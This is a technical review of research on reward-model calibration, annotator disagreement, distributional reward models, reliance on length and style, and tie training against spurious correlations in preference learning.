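For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained one version of the Bradley–Terry model on majority labels and another on every annotator's label as a separate example, which gives the same gradient as a soft label equal to the share of votes. They trained for up to ten epochs, evaluated a checkpoint every quarter epoch, and kept the best one.

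They also tested two larger existing models on MultiPref: Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a Bradley–Terry model, and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, whose training combined Bradley–Terry with regression on human scores. Both had trained on parts of HelpSteer2, so the researchers did not test them on that dataset. (Skywork has since released a new generation of models, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).)

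In the table, confidence is the average probability that the model assigns to the response it scores higher, so it can't fall below 0.50. In an agreed pair, no annotator rejected the majority's choice. A tied pair is one that most annotators called a tie. Accuracy is the share of individual annotators' preferences that the model predicts correctly.

| Bradley–Terry model | Test data | Confidence on agreed pairs | Confidence on tied pairs | Accuracy |
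|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | 65.1% |
| Llama 8B, majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 | 66.3% |
| Llama 8B, all labels | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 | 64.8% |
| Llama 8B, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 68.3% |
| Llama 8B, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 67.8% |

Zhang and colleagues found that the models' score differences on divided pairs were close to those on agreed pairs, even in models trained on all labels. For example, a regression model trained to predict combined HelpSteer2 scores directly had an average score difference of 1.57 on agreed pairs, 0.86 on tied pairs and 1.22 on divided pairs. On pairs where each response had an annotator who significantly preferred it, the difference was 1.34, or 85% of the difference on agreed pairs.

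The researchers also measured how well a small margin identifies a seriously divided pair, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, Skywork scored 0.494 and the Llama model with majority labels scored 0.458. The Nemotron model scored 0.400, so the divided pair had the larger margin 60% of the time.

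Nemotron's average score difference was 7.33 on pairs where annotators agreed and 3.48 on tied pairs. If these were Bradley–Terry margins, they would correspond to probabilities of 0.999 and 0.97, although the model predicted only 63.8% of preferences correctly. But its training wasn't purely Bradley–Terry, so its scores may not be meant as log-odds.

### What training on every label changed

The confidence figures give a rough test of calibration, because a calibrated model's average confidence in its choices equals its accuracy. Skywork's confidence was at least 0.76 on agreed and tied pairs, and about as high on divided pairs as on agreed ones. Its accuracy was 65.1%, so it was overconfident about individual annotators' choices by more than ten percentage points. The Llama model with majority labels was probably overconfident on MultiPref by around ten points. With all labels, the Llama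 model's confidence was 0.67 on agreed pairs and 0.58 on ties, close to its accuracy of 64.8%. These comparisons are approximate, because a tie has no correct answer and the accuracy figures may exclude ties.

So using all labels seems to have removed most of the average overconfidence on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, confidence on agreed pairs fell only from 0.75 to 0.72.

Removing majority voting doesn't explain the whole drop on MultiPref, because the size of the change varies too much between datasets. If we convert the average probabilities into margins, confidence on agreed pairs fell by a factor of about 1.9 on MultiPref and 1.2 on HelpSteer2. Four votes with ties broken at random are equivalent to a majority of three, which inflates the margins in the earlier table by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6. The drop on MultiPref is therefore larger than we would expect from removing majority voting,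 and the drop on HelpSteer2 is smaller. The runs may also have kept checkpoints from different points in training, so overfitting could have contributed different amounts to each.

Training on all labels didn't help the models identify divided pairs. AUROC went from 0.458 to 0.438 on MultiPref and from 0.482 to 0.489 on HelpSteer2. A model can be calibrated on average and still fail to identify these pairs. Suppose half the pairs have a 90–10 split and the other half a 50–50 split. A model that can't distinguish the two halves, but usually picks the more popular response in the first, does best by predicting about 0.70 for every pair. Its predictions are right 70% of the time, but it is underconfident on the first half and overconfident on the second.

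Despite this failure, the Bradley–Terry formula can represent an even split between annotators, because the model is free to learn a margin of zero. But a small margin can also mean that the model is uncertain which response is better. If one answer contains a subtle error that every annotator noticed and the model missed, the pair gets a small margin even though the annotators agree. A pair that splits three to one has a calibrated margin of 1.10, yet it counts as divided if one of the preferences is significant. Even a well-calibrated reward model might therefore have an AUROC well below 1.

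The experiment also doesn't show which features caused the confident predictions. Annotators often disagreed about length, so an inflated length weight could produce large score margins on pairs that divided them, but a well-calibrated preference for some other quality could do the same.

### Reward models with a mean and a spread

Average votes can't distinguish a pair of responses that everyone considers equal from a pair that splits annotators into two camps. In both cases, each response would get half the votes if annotators had to choose, and the calibrated margin is zero. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about soft labels, which preserve the vote share but let a Bradley–Terry model express disagreement only by shrinking the margin.

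A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, the scores that different annotators would give response A follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The difference between the scores of two responses then also follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A-r_B\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

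The correlation ρ accounts for annotators giving similar scores to similar responses. During training, the researchers set ρ in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The researchers train the model to match its predicted shares of these labels to the annotators' actual labels.

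Suppose two responses have equal means. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that only 13% will call it a tie, 31% will significantly prefer A, and 31% will significantly prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model would give the pair a margin of zero in both cases.

To detect divided pairs, Zhang and colleagues compute

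$$|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

and treat low values as a sign of disagreement. They chose λ on 500 development examples. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5, and measured disagreement by multiplying the probabilities of a 1 and a 5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
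|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread, winner only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The reported AUROC gain of 0.16 matches the improvement from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref, and the classifier's gain on HelpSteer2 is about the same size. The improvement came with little loss of accuracy. But an AUROC of 0.615 still indicates weak detection, and over a quarter of the gain only brings the baseline up to chance (0.5). Reversing the rule for Nemotron, so that a large margin signals disagreement, would give an AUROC of 0.600 without new training.

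The "winner only" model, which ignores ties and the strength of preference, did much worse. This may be partly because data that record only who won can't determine the scale of the rewards. Fang and colleagues prove that, with such data, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged. The scale affects reinforcement learning with a fixed β. In the graded model, the fixed boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 set the scale.

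Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two additional labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which the standard normal distribution function equals the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds. The standard deviation and mean are then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

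For example, with thresholds at −1 and 1, probabilities of 84% and 16% of exceeding them imply a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. They report better reward models and policies on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, the threshold labels came from the scores of another reward model or an AI judge, so the estimated spread may measure both how much people disagree and how hard that scorer is to predict.

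A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it fits poorly when annotators split into opposing groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that individual HelpSteer2 judgments often cluster or fall at the extremes. It proposes a model whose predicted distribution can have several peaks, and finds that multiple peaks appear more often where annotators disagree more.

With any of these models, a developer must still decide how to turn the predictions into the single reward per response that reinforcement learning requires. Using only the predicted mean discards the information about disagreement. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing pairs that divide annotators or handling them separately.

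### Direct measurements of calibration

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts n predictions into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{observed frequency}_b-\text{average prediction}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin b. Pairwise data require an extra step. If the preferred response always comes first, the first response wins every time, and every model looks underconfident. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including each pair a second time in reverse order.

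Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the ECE of the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the Ties domain, so every remaining question had four responses. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, turns four scores into probabilities of being the best response:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

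With scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, for example, the first response gets a probability of 0.71. The researchers pooled the probabilities for all four responses and sorted them into ten bins of equal width. (Their appendix prints the formula with plain scores in place of the exponentials, which for a Bradley–Terry model is correct only if those scores have already been exponentiated.)

They found that better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The relationship was strongest in the Focus and Safety domains and weakest in Math and precise instruction following. They suggest that responses in the latter two domains are either right or wrong, and that a small error can make a response wrong without changing the model's confidence much.

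ECE uses absolute differences, so it doesn't reveal whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. The correlation with accuracy isn't decisive either, but extreme overconfidence would produce it automatically. Consider a model that always gives its favourite response a probability near 1 and the others a probability near 0. If it is right with frequency a, its ECE is

$$\tfrac14(1-a)+\tfrac34\cdot\frac{1-a}{3}=\frac{1-a}{2}$$

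A model with 70% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.15, and one with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.05. A model that gives every response a probability of 0.25 has an ECE of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Anthropic's calibration curves are more informative because they show the direction of the error at each score difference.

RewardBench 2 also tests a different kind of uncertainty from MultiPref. Each of its questions has one correct response, so a perfect model would always be certain. So a low ECE on RewardBench 2 doesn't show that a model would be suitably unsure about pairs that divide people over length or format.

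*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% and an accuracy of 69.6% for its baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B, on the older RewardBench. A reward model that predicts a probability for each quality rating reduced ECE to 10.6%, and a version with an additional training technique reduced it to 5.2%. Accuracy also rose, to 81.0% and 90.9%, so the better calibration may simply reflect fewer wrong answers. The ECE calculation grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good, so the figures aren't comparable with those from pairwise probabilities. The paper credits the additional technique with preventing overconfidence, but its ECE figures also don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

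## Reliance on length and lists in Skywork-trained models and WorldPM

Too much weight on length or lists could explain why reward models are so confident about many pairs that divide annotators. Several studies report that reward models favour long or list-formatted responses more than people do, which researchers usually call over-reliance. This over-reliance would be a sign of overfitting if the models had exaggerated a preference in their labels by training on them too many times, but the models could also have learned the preference from the labels in a single pass.

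### Pairs of responses that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

For each feature, the researchers collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add the feature, and rewrote the result to remove it. Rewriting also changes other details of a text, so the researchers left out the original answer and compared the two rewrites, which both contain similar changes. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

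The table gives the results for three features. The training column comes from a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs and includes only pairs in which exactly one response had the feature.

| Feature | Training pairs won by the response with the feature | Rewritten pairs where people preferred it | Rewritten pairs where the models preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | about 90% | 89.5% |
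| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Length | – | 33.7% | 60.1% |

The models chose long and jargon-laden responses far more often than people did, but chose lists about as often. They chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs, well above the human rate, and chose sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues use "miscalibration" for the share of pairs on which a model and the human majority disagree, which averaged 39.4%. This isn't calibration in the sense of probabilities that match frequencies. Even a well-calibrated model will often disagree with a panel of three about a pair that divides people. The length pairs divided people a great deal. On average, 71.9% of the votes on a pair went with the majority, while three coin flips would give 75%. (Annotators could also declare a tie, which may have lowered the figure.)

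The researchers then correlated the presence of each feature with the choices on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation over the five features was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences, but that ratio ignores the correlations' opposite signs.

### What the training labels favoured

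The people who judged the rewritten pairs did not label the Skywork data, so we have to compare the models with the training labels to find out whether the models exaggerated their training data.

In the training sample, structure and jargon correlated positively with the label. People's choices on the rewritten pairs had a much higher correlation with structure than the training labels did, and a lower one with jargon. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the two correlations were about the same.

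The evidence for exaggeration is therefore mixed. The training labels favoured jargon in slightly more than half of the relevant training pairs, while the models preferred it in slightly fewer than half of the rewritten pairs. The models overvalued jargon compared with the new annotators, but not obviously compared with their own training labels. For length, people rejected the longer version in two thirds of the rewritten pairs. If the training labels had a similar correlation with length, they did not favour longer responses either, so the models' preference for length can't simply be an exaggeration of the labels.

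The labels also aren't all human judgments. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning in Practice* that one part of the Skywork data pairs a response from an instruction-tuned model, labelled as chosen, with one from a base model, labelled as rejected. Responses with lists could be labelled as chosen in many of these pairs just because instruction-tuned models tend to write lists.

### Why choices exaggerate feature weights

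Comparing choices has a more basic problem. Suppose that a reward model can detect only lists, and that the response with the list won 65.5% of the training pairs. The calibrated weight for lists is

$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345}\approx 0.64$$

With this weight, the model gives the response with the list a 65.5% chance of winning, which is exactly right. But that response gets the higher score in every pair, so the model chooses it 100% of the time.

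Correlations of yes-or-no choices have the same flaw. If the response with the feature is equally likely to come first or second, and wins a share p of the choices, the correlation between feature and choice is

$$r=2p-1$$

This gives 0.31 for the labels and 1 for the model. The correlation has more than tripled, although the model exaggerates nothing.

In real reward models, the margin also depends on other differences between the two responses. Suppose these differences add a normally distributed amount with mean zero to the margin. The table shows what happens to the same calibrated weight of 0.64 as the standard deviation of that amount changes.

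| Standard deviation of the other differences | How often the model picks the list | Correlation of its choices with lists | Average probability it gives the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 74% | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The average probability barely changes, while the share of choices varies from 63% to 99%. Rewriting a response to change only one feature keeps the other differences small, so the better an experiment isolates a feature, the more the share of choices exaggerates that feature's weight.

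The 89.5% that Bharadwaj and colleagues observed for lists is equally consistent with a calibrated model and a badly overconfident one, because choices depend only on how large a feature's weight is relative to everything else that affects the margin. A calibrated weight of 0.64 would fit if those other influences had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Tripling all scores would then leave every choice unchanged but raise the average probability for the list from 0.65 to 0.80.

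To measure the weight itself, a researcher would need to average the margins or the predicted probabilities over the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues had the margins, because they scored both versions of each response. A majority vote also exaggerates human preferences. If every pair divided annotators in the same proportion, a length preference of 33.7% among panels of three would correspond to about 39% among individuals, and the calibrated margin of the longer response would be about −0.45.

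None of this explains the results for length. A model calibrated to these annotators would usually choose the shorter version, but the four models chose the longer one in 60.1% of cases. They therefore give length more weight than these annotators did, though their choices don't show how much more or whether overfitting is responsible.

### One epoch on the Skywork data

Bharadwaj and colleagues do not report how many epochs the four models were trained for. Malik and colleagues list Skywork's reward models among those trained for two or more epochs, so repeated passes over the data could have contributed.

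Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same Skywork data for one epoch and tested them on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style, while in normal pairs both responses have the same style. Their models can be compared with two of the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, which were Skywork's own releases, built on base models that Wang and colleagues also used.

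| Base model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | One epoch | 87.7% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Skywork's release | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One epoch | 86.2% | 71.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork's release | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |

All four models scored below 50% on hard pairs, so an elaborate style outweighed correctness more often than not. One epoch of training was enough to produce this effect. The gap between easy and hard pairs was larger in Skywork's release than after one epoch for Gemma (47 points versus 43), but smaller for Llama (21 versus 40). The comparison therefore shows no consistent sign that longer training increased the reliance on style, though the recipes may differ in more than the number of epochs.

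RM-Bench accuracies also depend only on which response the model scores higher, but because the benchmark varies both correctness and style, they allow a rough estimate of relative weight. On mathematics, a Gemma 2 9B model trained for one epoch scored 88.7% on easy pairs, 60.6% on normal pairs and 21.4% on hard pairs. If the margins are normally distributed with the same spread in each group, these accuracies imply that correctness moves the margin by about 0.27 standard deviations and style by about 1.0, nearly four times as much. The corresponding ratio in the Skywork labels is unknown, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the model exaggerated it.

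Reweighting the training data reduced the model's reliance on style. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each training pair affected the model's loss on easy and hard pairs, reweighted the training pairs accordingly, and trained again for one epoch. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the labels for those pairs. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy pairs, while overall accuracy barely changed. They used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to evaluate the result, so the improvement may not be as large on other tests. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

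Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the four models for three epochs on 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature, after adding the feature to the rejected response in most pairs. The models then chose the longer version 15 points less often, the jargon-laden version 26 points less often and the vague version 30 points less often, and their RewardBench scores changed little. Repeated training on labels that penalise a feature can evidently reduce a model's reliance on it.

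### WorldPM

*WorldPM* offers a cleaner test of whether over-reliance requires repeated training on the same data. A team at Alibaba and Fudan University trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites. Each pair's label marks the answer with more net votes from users. The models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and each trained on every pair only once.

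On held-out pairs from the same source, the team measured how strongly the labels and the models' predictions correlated with which answer was longer and which had more markdown (the markup for headings, lists and bold text). The labels correlated positively with both style measures. The predictions correlated more strongly, but this correlation tended to fall as the models got larger and were trained on more data.

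Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter answer had won. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second grew with the logarithm of the amount of data. According to the team, the model first learns the pattern that fits most pairs, and then has to find features that explain both groups in order to fit the exceptions.

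These results again measure choices, and a perfectly calibrated model could produce them. Suppose that length adds 0.55 to the margin of the longer answer, and that everything else the model can detect adds a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1.28. If the resulting probabilities are exactly right, the longer answer wins 60% of pairs, close to the 59.6% in the StackExchange comparisons used by *A Long Way to Go*. The model is right on 82% of the pairs that the longer answer won and 57% of the pairs that the shorter answer won, which matches WorldPM's early accuracy. It chooses the longer answer in 67% of pairs, so its choices correlate with length at 0.33, compared with 0.21 for the labels.

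Now suppose the model learns to detect more features, so the standard deviation rises to 1.7, while the longer answer still wins 60% of pairs. Accuracy rises from 57% to 65% where the shorter answer won, but only from 82% to 84% where the longer answer won. The correlation between the model's choices and length falls from 0.33 to 0.29. The weight of length falls relative to the other differences, but its calibrated value rises from 0.55 to 0.63, because a larger weight is necessary to keep the same overall win rate when other differences more often outweigh length.

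WorldPM's length weight may have behaved differently, falling with more training. Longer answers on StackExchange often reflect more effort, so the models may have used length as a proxy for quality until they could detect quality directly. The correlations don't show which of these possibilities is correct.

The WorldPM team used a regression elsewhere in the study that could help. It predicts the label from the model's margin and the difference in style:

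$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(r_A-r_B)+\beta\,(z_A-z_B)\big)$$

Here z measures a style feature such as length. If a researcher fitted this regression to held-out labels from the training source, a calibrated reward model would give α = 1 and β = 0. An α below 1 would mean the reward model is overconfident, and a negative β would mean it gives too much weight to style.

The team instead fitted the regression to other test sets, to remove the effect of style from its comparison of models. The style terms made little difference on labels from trained annotators. On crowdsourced and GPT-4 labels, the style terms lowered the loss more for larger models and after more training. This suggests that these judges rewarded style more than the larger models did. The same model can therefore appear to rely too much on style compared with its training labels and too little compared with another group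 of judges.

WorldPM's models showed the usual signs of over-reliance even though they never trained on the same pair twice, so those signs aren't evidence that a reward model has overfitted through repetition. The signs weakened as training continued on fresh data, whereas in the worked example the weight on length grew with each further pass over the same pairs.

### Length over several epochs

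A direct test would measure feature weights after each epoch. A brief search turned up no study that does this for reward models. *A Long Way to Go* comes closest. It analyzes models trained for five epochs on three datasets.

In its main results, the longer response won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, a set of human judgments of answers to questions. When the trained reward model scored eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72. The corresponding figures were 59.6% and 0.55 for the StackExchange data, and 63.1% and 0.67 for RLCD, a set of conversations with automatically generated preferences.

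The correlation of 0.72 between length and score doesn't measure the weight of length, so comparing it with the 55.7% win rate doesn't show how much the model exaggerates that weight. If length were the only thing that affected the score, the correlation could be 1 however small the weight. The WebGPT model predicted only 61.5% of labels correctly, less than the models for the other two datasets. If a model detects little besides length, its scores will correlate highly with length even if the weight is calibrated.

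To test how much of the correlation came from the labels, the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on StackExchange, which suggests that most of it came from the imbalance in the labels. Accuracy also fell, to 52.6% and 61.9%. On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62. Length in that dataset may be correlated with other features that the labels favour, in which case balancing by length alone would not remove the correlation.

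For the five-epoch analysis, the researchers averaged each training pair's margin over epochs two through five. Most averages were close to zero, and the few large ones were related to response length. When a model was confidently wrong about a training pair, it had almost always preferred the longer response to the shorter one that had won.

A model that had memorised the exceptions would give them positive margins. In these runs, many exceptions still had clearly negative margins on average, so the models relied on length without having memorised these exceptions. The averages could mask a late change, such as margins on the exceptions becoming positive only in the fifth epoch. They also don't show whether the weight of length was rising or falling.

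### Larger datasets and newer models

Newer reward models trained on more data rely less on style. Skywork's first-generation model based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 77,000 pairs, scored 70.5% on RM-Bench's easy pairs and 49.3% on its hard pairs. The second-generation model with the same base, trained on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, scores 97.0% and 86.5%. Another version, trained on the 40-million-pair set, scores 97.6% and 93.5%.

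These gains can't be credited to the amount of data alone, because Skywork also selected its pairs more carefully. Accuracy on hard pairs also rises with model size, from 54.8% for a Qwen3-based model with 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% for one with 8 billion, both trained on the same new data.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) still found rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and reward in recent reward models. Part of this correlation may be justified, since a longer answer can be a better one. More data from the same judges only brings the weight of length closer to its calibrated value, so it can't remove a preference for length that the judges have.

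## Spurious weight with unlimited data, and training on ties

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can learn to favour longer responses even from judges who care only about quality, and that unlimited data doesn't prevent this. If so, reward models can give weight to spurious features without overfitting, and the finite-sample inflation in the worked example would add to that weight.

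### Two channels

Their analysis, presented at ICML 2026, concerns direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO scores a response by multiplying the change in its log-probability since the start of training by β, and fits these scores with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The analysis uses log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. Training changes only the weights, so DPO amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. When β is 1 and the weights start at zero, as in the formulas below, DPO is identical to fitting a linear reward model, so the results apply to reward models too.

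Causal features determine how good a response really is, and spurious features don't. Let $d$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The analysis uses two averages over all pairs, the mean difference μ and the matrix Σ of average products:

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}[d],\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[d\,d^{\top}]$$

A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. Mean spurious bias occurs when chosen responses have more of the feature on average than rejected ones. Correlation leakage occurs when differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in a causal feature, for example because better answers tend to be longer.

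Moya and colleagues assume that margins stay well below 1, so that the error σ(−m) is close to 1/2 − m/4. The gradient of the average loss is then −μ/2 + Σθ/4, where θ is the list of weights, and training comes to rest when

$$\Sigma\,\theta=2\mu$$

Their main theorem also assumes that no feature is an exact combination of the others. Under that assumption, the spurious weights are "generically" different from zero if either channel is open. The sample size doesn't appear in the equation because μ and Σ describe the whole distribution of pairs. More data from that distribution brings the fitted weights closer to this solution, including its spurious part.

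### An example with two features

Suppose that the only features are quality and length, each scaled so that its squared difference averages 1, and that their differences have an average product of ρ. The solution is

$$\theta_{\text{quality}}=\frac{2(\mu_{\text{quality}}-\rho\,\mu_{\text{length}})}{1-\rho^2},\qquad \theta_{\text{length}}=\frac{2(\mu_{\text{length}}-\rho\,\mu_{\text{quality}})}{1-\rho^2}$$

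The table gives four cases in which chosen responses are better by 0.2 units on average.

| Mean length difference | ρ | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the third case only the correlation is present, and the length weight is negative. Better responses are usually longer here, but the chosen responses are not longer than the rejected ones, so the judges must have penalized length. Describing this channel as weight that leaks from quality to length is therefore misleading, at least when quality has a positive weight. In the fourth case both channels are present, but their effects cancel exactly.

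### Why a correct Bradley–Terry fit gives length no weight

The fourth case looks like a coincidence, but it is what happens whenever judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model can detect everything they care about. Suppose that judges prefer the first response with probability σ(w × the quality difference) and ignore length. For a pair with feature difference $d$, the chosen response's features exceed the rejected one's by $d$ with that probability and by $-d$ otherwise. For small margins, the average is $\tfrac12 w\,d_{\text{quality}}\,d$. Averaging over all pairs gives

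$$\mu_{\text{quality}}=\frac w2,\qquad \mu_{\text{length}}=\frac{\rho w}{2}$$

The mean length difference is exactly ρ times the mean quality difference, so the length weight is zero no matter how strongly length and quality are correlated. The result also holds for large margins, by the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues, because only a length weight of zero reproduces the judges' probabilities.

The theorem excludes this case with the word "generically". Its proof sets aside exact cancellation because it would almost never occur if μ and Σ were picked independently. But the way a judge chooses links μ to Σ. Which response wins affects μ but not Σ, because swapping the responses reverses the sign of every difference and leaves the products unchanged. Moya and colleagues assume that changing only spurious features leaves preferences unchanged. Unlike the correctly specified case, they don't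 assume a Bradley–Terry judge whose causal features the model can fully detect, and they let μ and Σ vary freely.

One of their simulations compares three ways of generating 10,000 comparisons with five causal and five spurious features. When they drew the feature differences directly, with no judge, the spurious weights approached the predicted value. When a Bradley–Terry judge used only the causal features, the spurious weights rose above the prediction, then drifted down but were still above it when training ended. In the third version, the judge also rewarded the spurious features, so it was correct to give them weight.

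Moya and colleagues attribute the overshoot to margins that had grown too large for the approximation. But a spurious weight would rise and then fall even with small margins, because the first gradient step moves every weight in proportion to μ. In the two-feature example with ρ = 0.5, length initially gets half as much weight as quality. The length weight peaks at 19% of the final quality weight, when the quality weight is at 62% of its final value, and then falls to zero. Stopping early can therefore leave a spurious weight that longer training on fresh data would remove.

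In another simulation, accuracy on pairs in which the spurious features had changed sign levelled off just below chance as the number of comparisons grew to 50,000. This result is harder to interpret because, according to the listed settings, the labels followed a Bradley–Terry model of the causal features alone, which should leave the spurious features without weight. A cap on the size of the weights could give the spurious features some weight, but with the stated correlation of 0.75, that shouldn't be enough to push accuracy below chance.

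### When the model can't fully detect quality

The argument is stronger if the reward model detects quality only imperfectly. Suppose that judges respond to true quality, but the model sees quality plus independent noise of variance v. Quality and length differences both have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ. The same equation then gives

$$\frac{\theta_{\text{length}}}{\theta_{\text{quality}}}=\frac{\rho\,v}{1-\rho^2}$$

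With ρ = 0.5 and noise as variable as quality (v = 1), length gets two thirds as much weight per unit as the quality signal. When the noise variance is a quarter as large, length gets one sixth as much. If the features are normally distributed, these ratios stay the same when judges always pick the better response, so the effect doesn't require wrong labels. The lower weight on length when there is less noise also fits WorldPM, where larger models relied less on style and could presumably detect quality better.

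The length weight in this example is calibrated, because length does help predict the labels once the quality signal is noisy. Temperature scaling doesn't change the ratio of the length weight to the quality weight, and training reaches that ratio without early stopping. The same was true of lists in the earlier example, where the model couldn't detect correctness.

A spurious weight on length does no harm as long as the relationship between length and quality stays the same. Moya and colleagues split the loss in deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks with more data, and a shift error, which doesn't. When the causal statistics stay the same, the shift error depends to first order on the spurious weights times the change in the mean differences in spurious features. Reinforcement learning is likely to change these mean differences, because a policy can make its answers longer without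 making them better.

### How ties remove the weight

The proposed remedy, tie training, adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features. Each tie gets a randomly chosen winner and enters the usual loss as an ordinary comparison. If the model gives a tie a margin of m, its expected loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(m)+\ln\sigma(-m)\big]=\ln\!\big(2\cosh\tfrac m2\big)\approx \ln2+\frac{m^2}{8}$$

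and the slope is ½ tanh(m/2), or about m/4 near zero. The loss is smallest at a margin of zero, which is the calibrated margin for an even split. If the two responses differ only by δ units of length, the margin is δ times the length weight, and the tie adds a penalty of about

$$\frac{\delta^2\,\theta_{\text{length}}^2}{8}$$

The penalty from ties doesn't include the quality weight, whereas iterative data smoothing penalises all weights and can shrink the weight on a rare but important feature such as correctness. Ties also have no effect on a model whose length weight is already zero.

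In the example with noisy quality, suppose that 30% of the training pairs are ties whose responses differ by two units of length. The ratio of length weight to quality weight falls from 0.67 to 0.20, and the quality weight rises by 11% because the length weight no longer captures part of the effect of quality. The model predicts the original labels slightly less well, since it uses less of the information in length.

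Moya and colleagues prove a more general bound. Let α be the share of ordinary comparisons, λ₀ the average squared difference in each spurious feature in those comparisons, and σ² the same average in the ties. If the spurious features are uncorrelated with each other in both sets, the spurious weights shrink at least to the fraction

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

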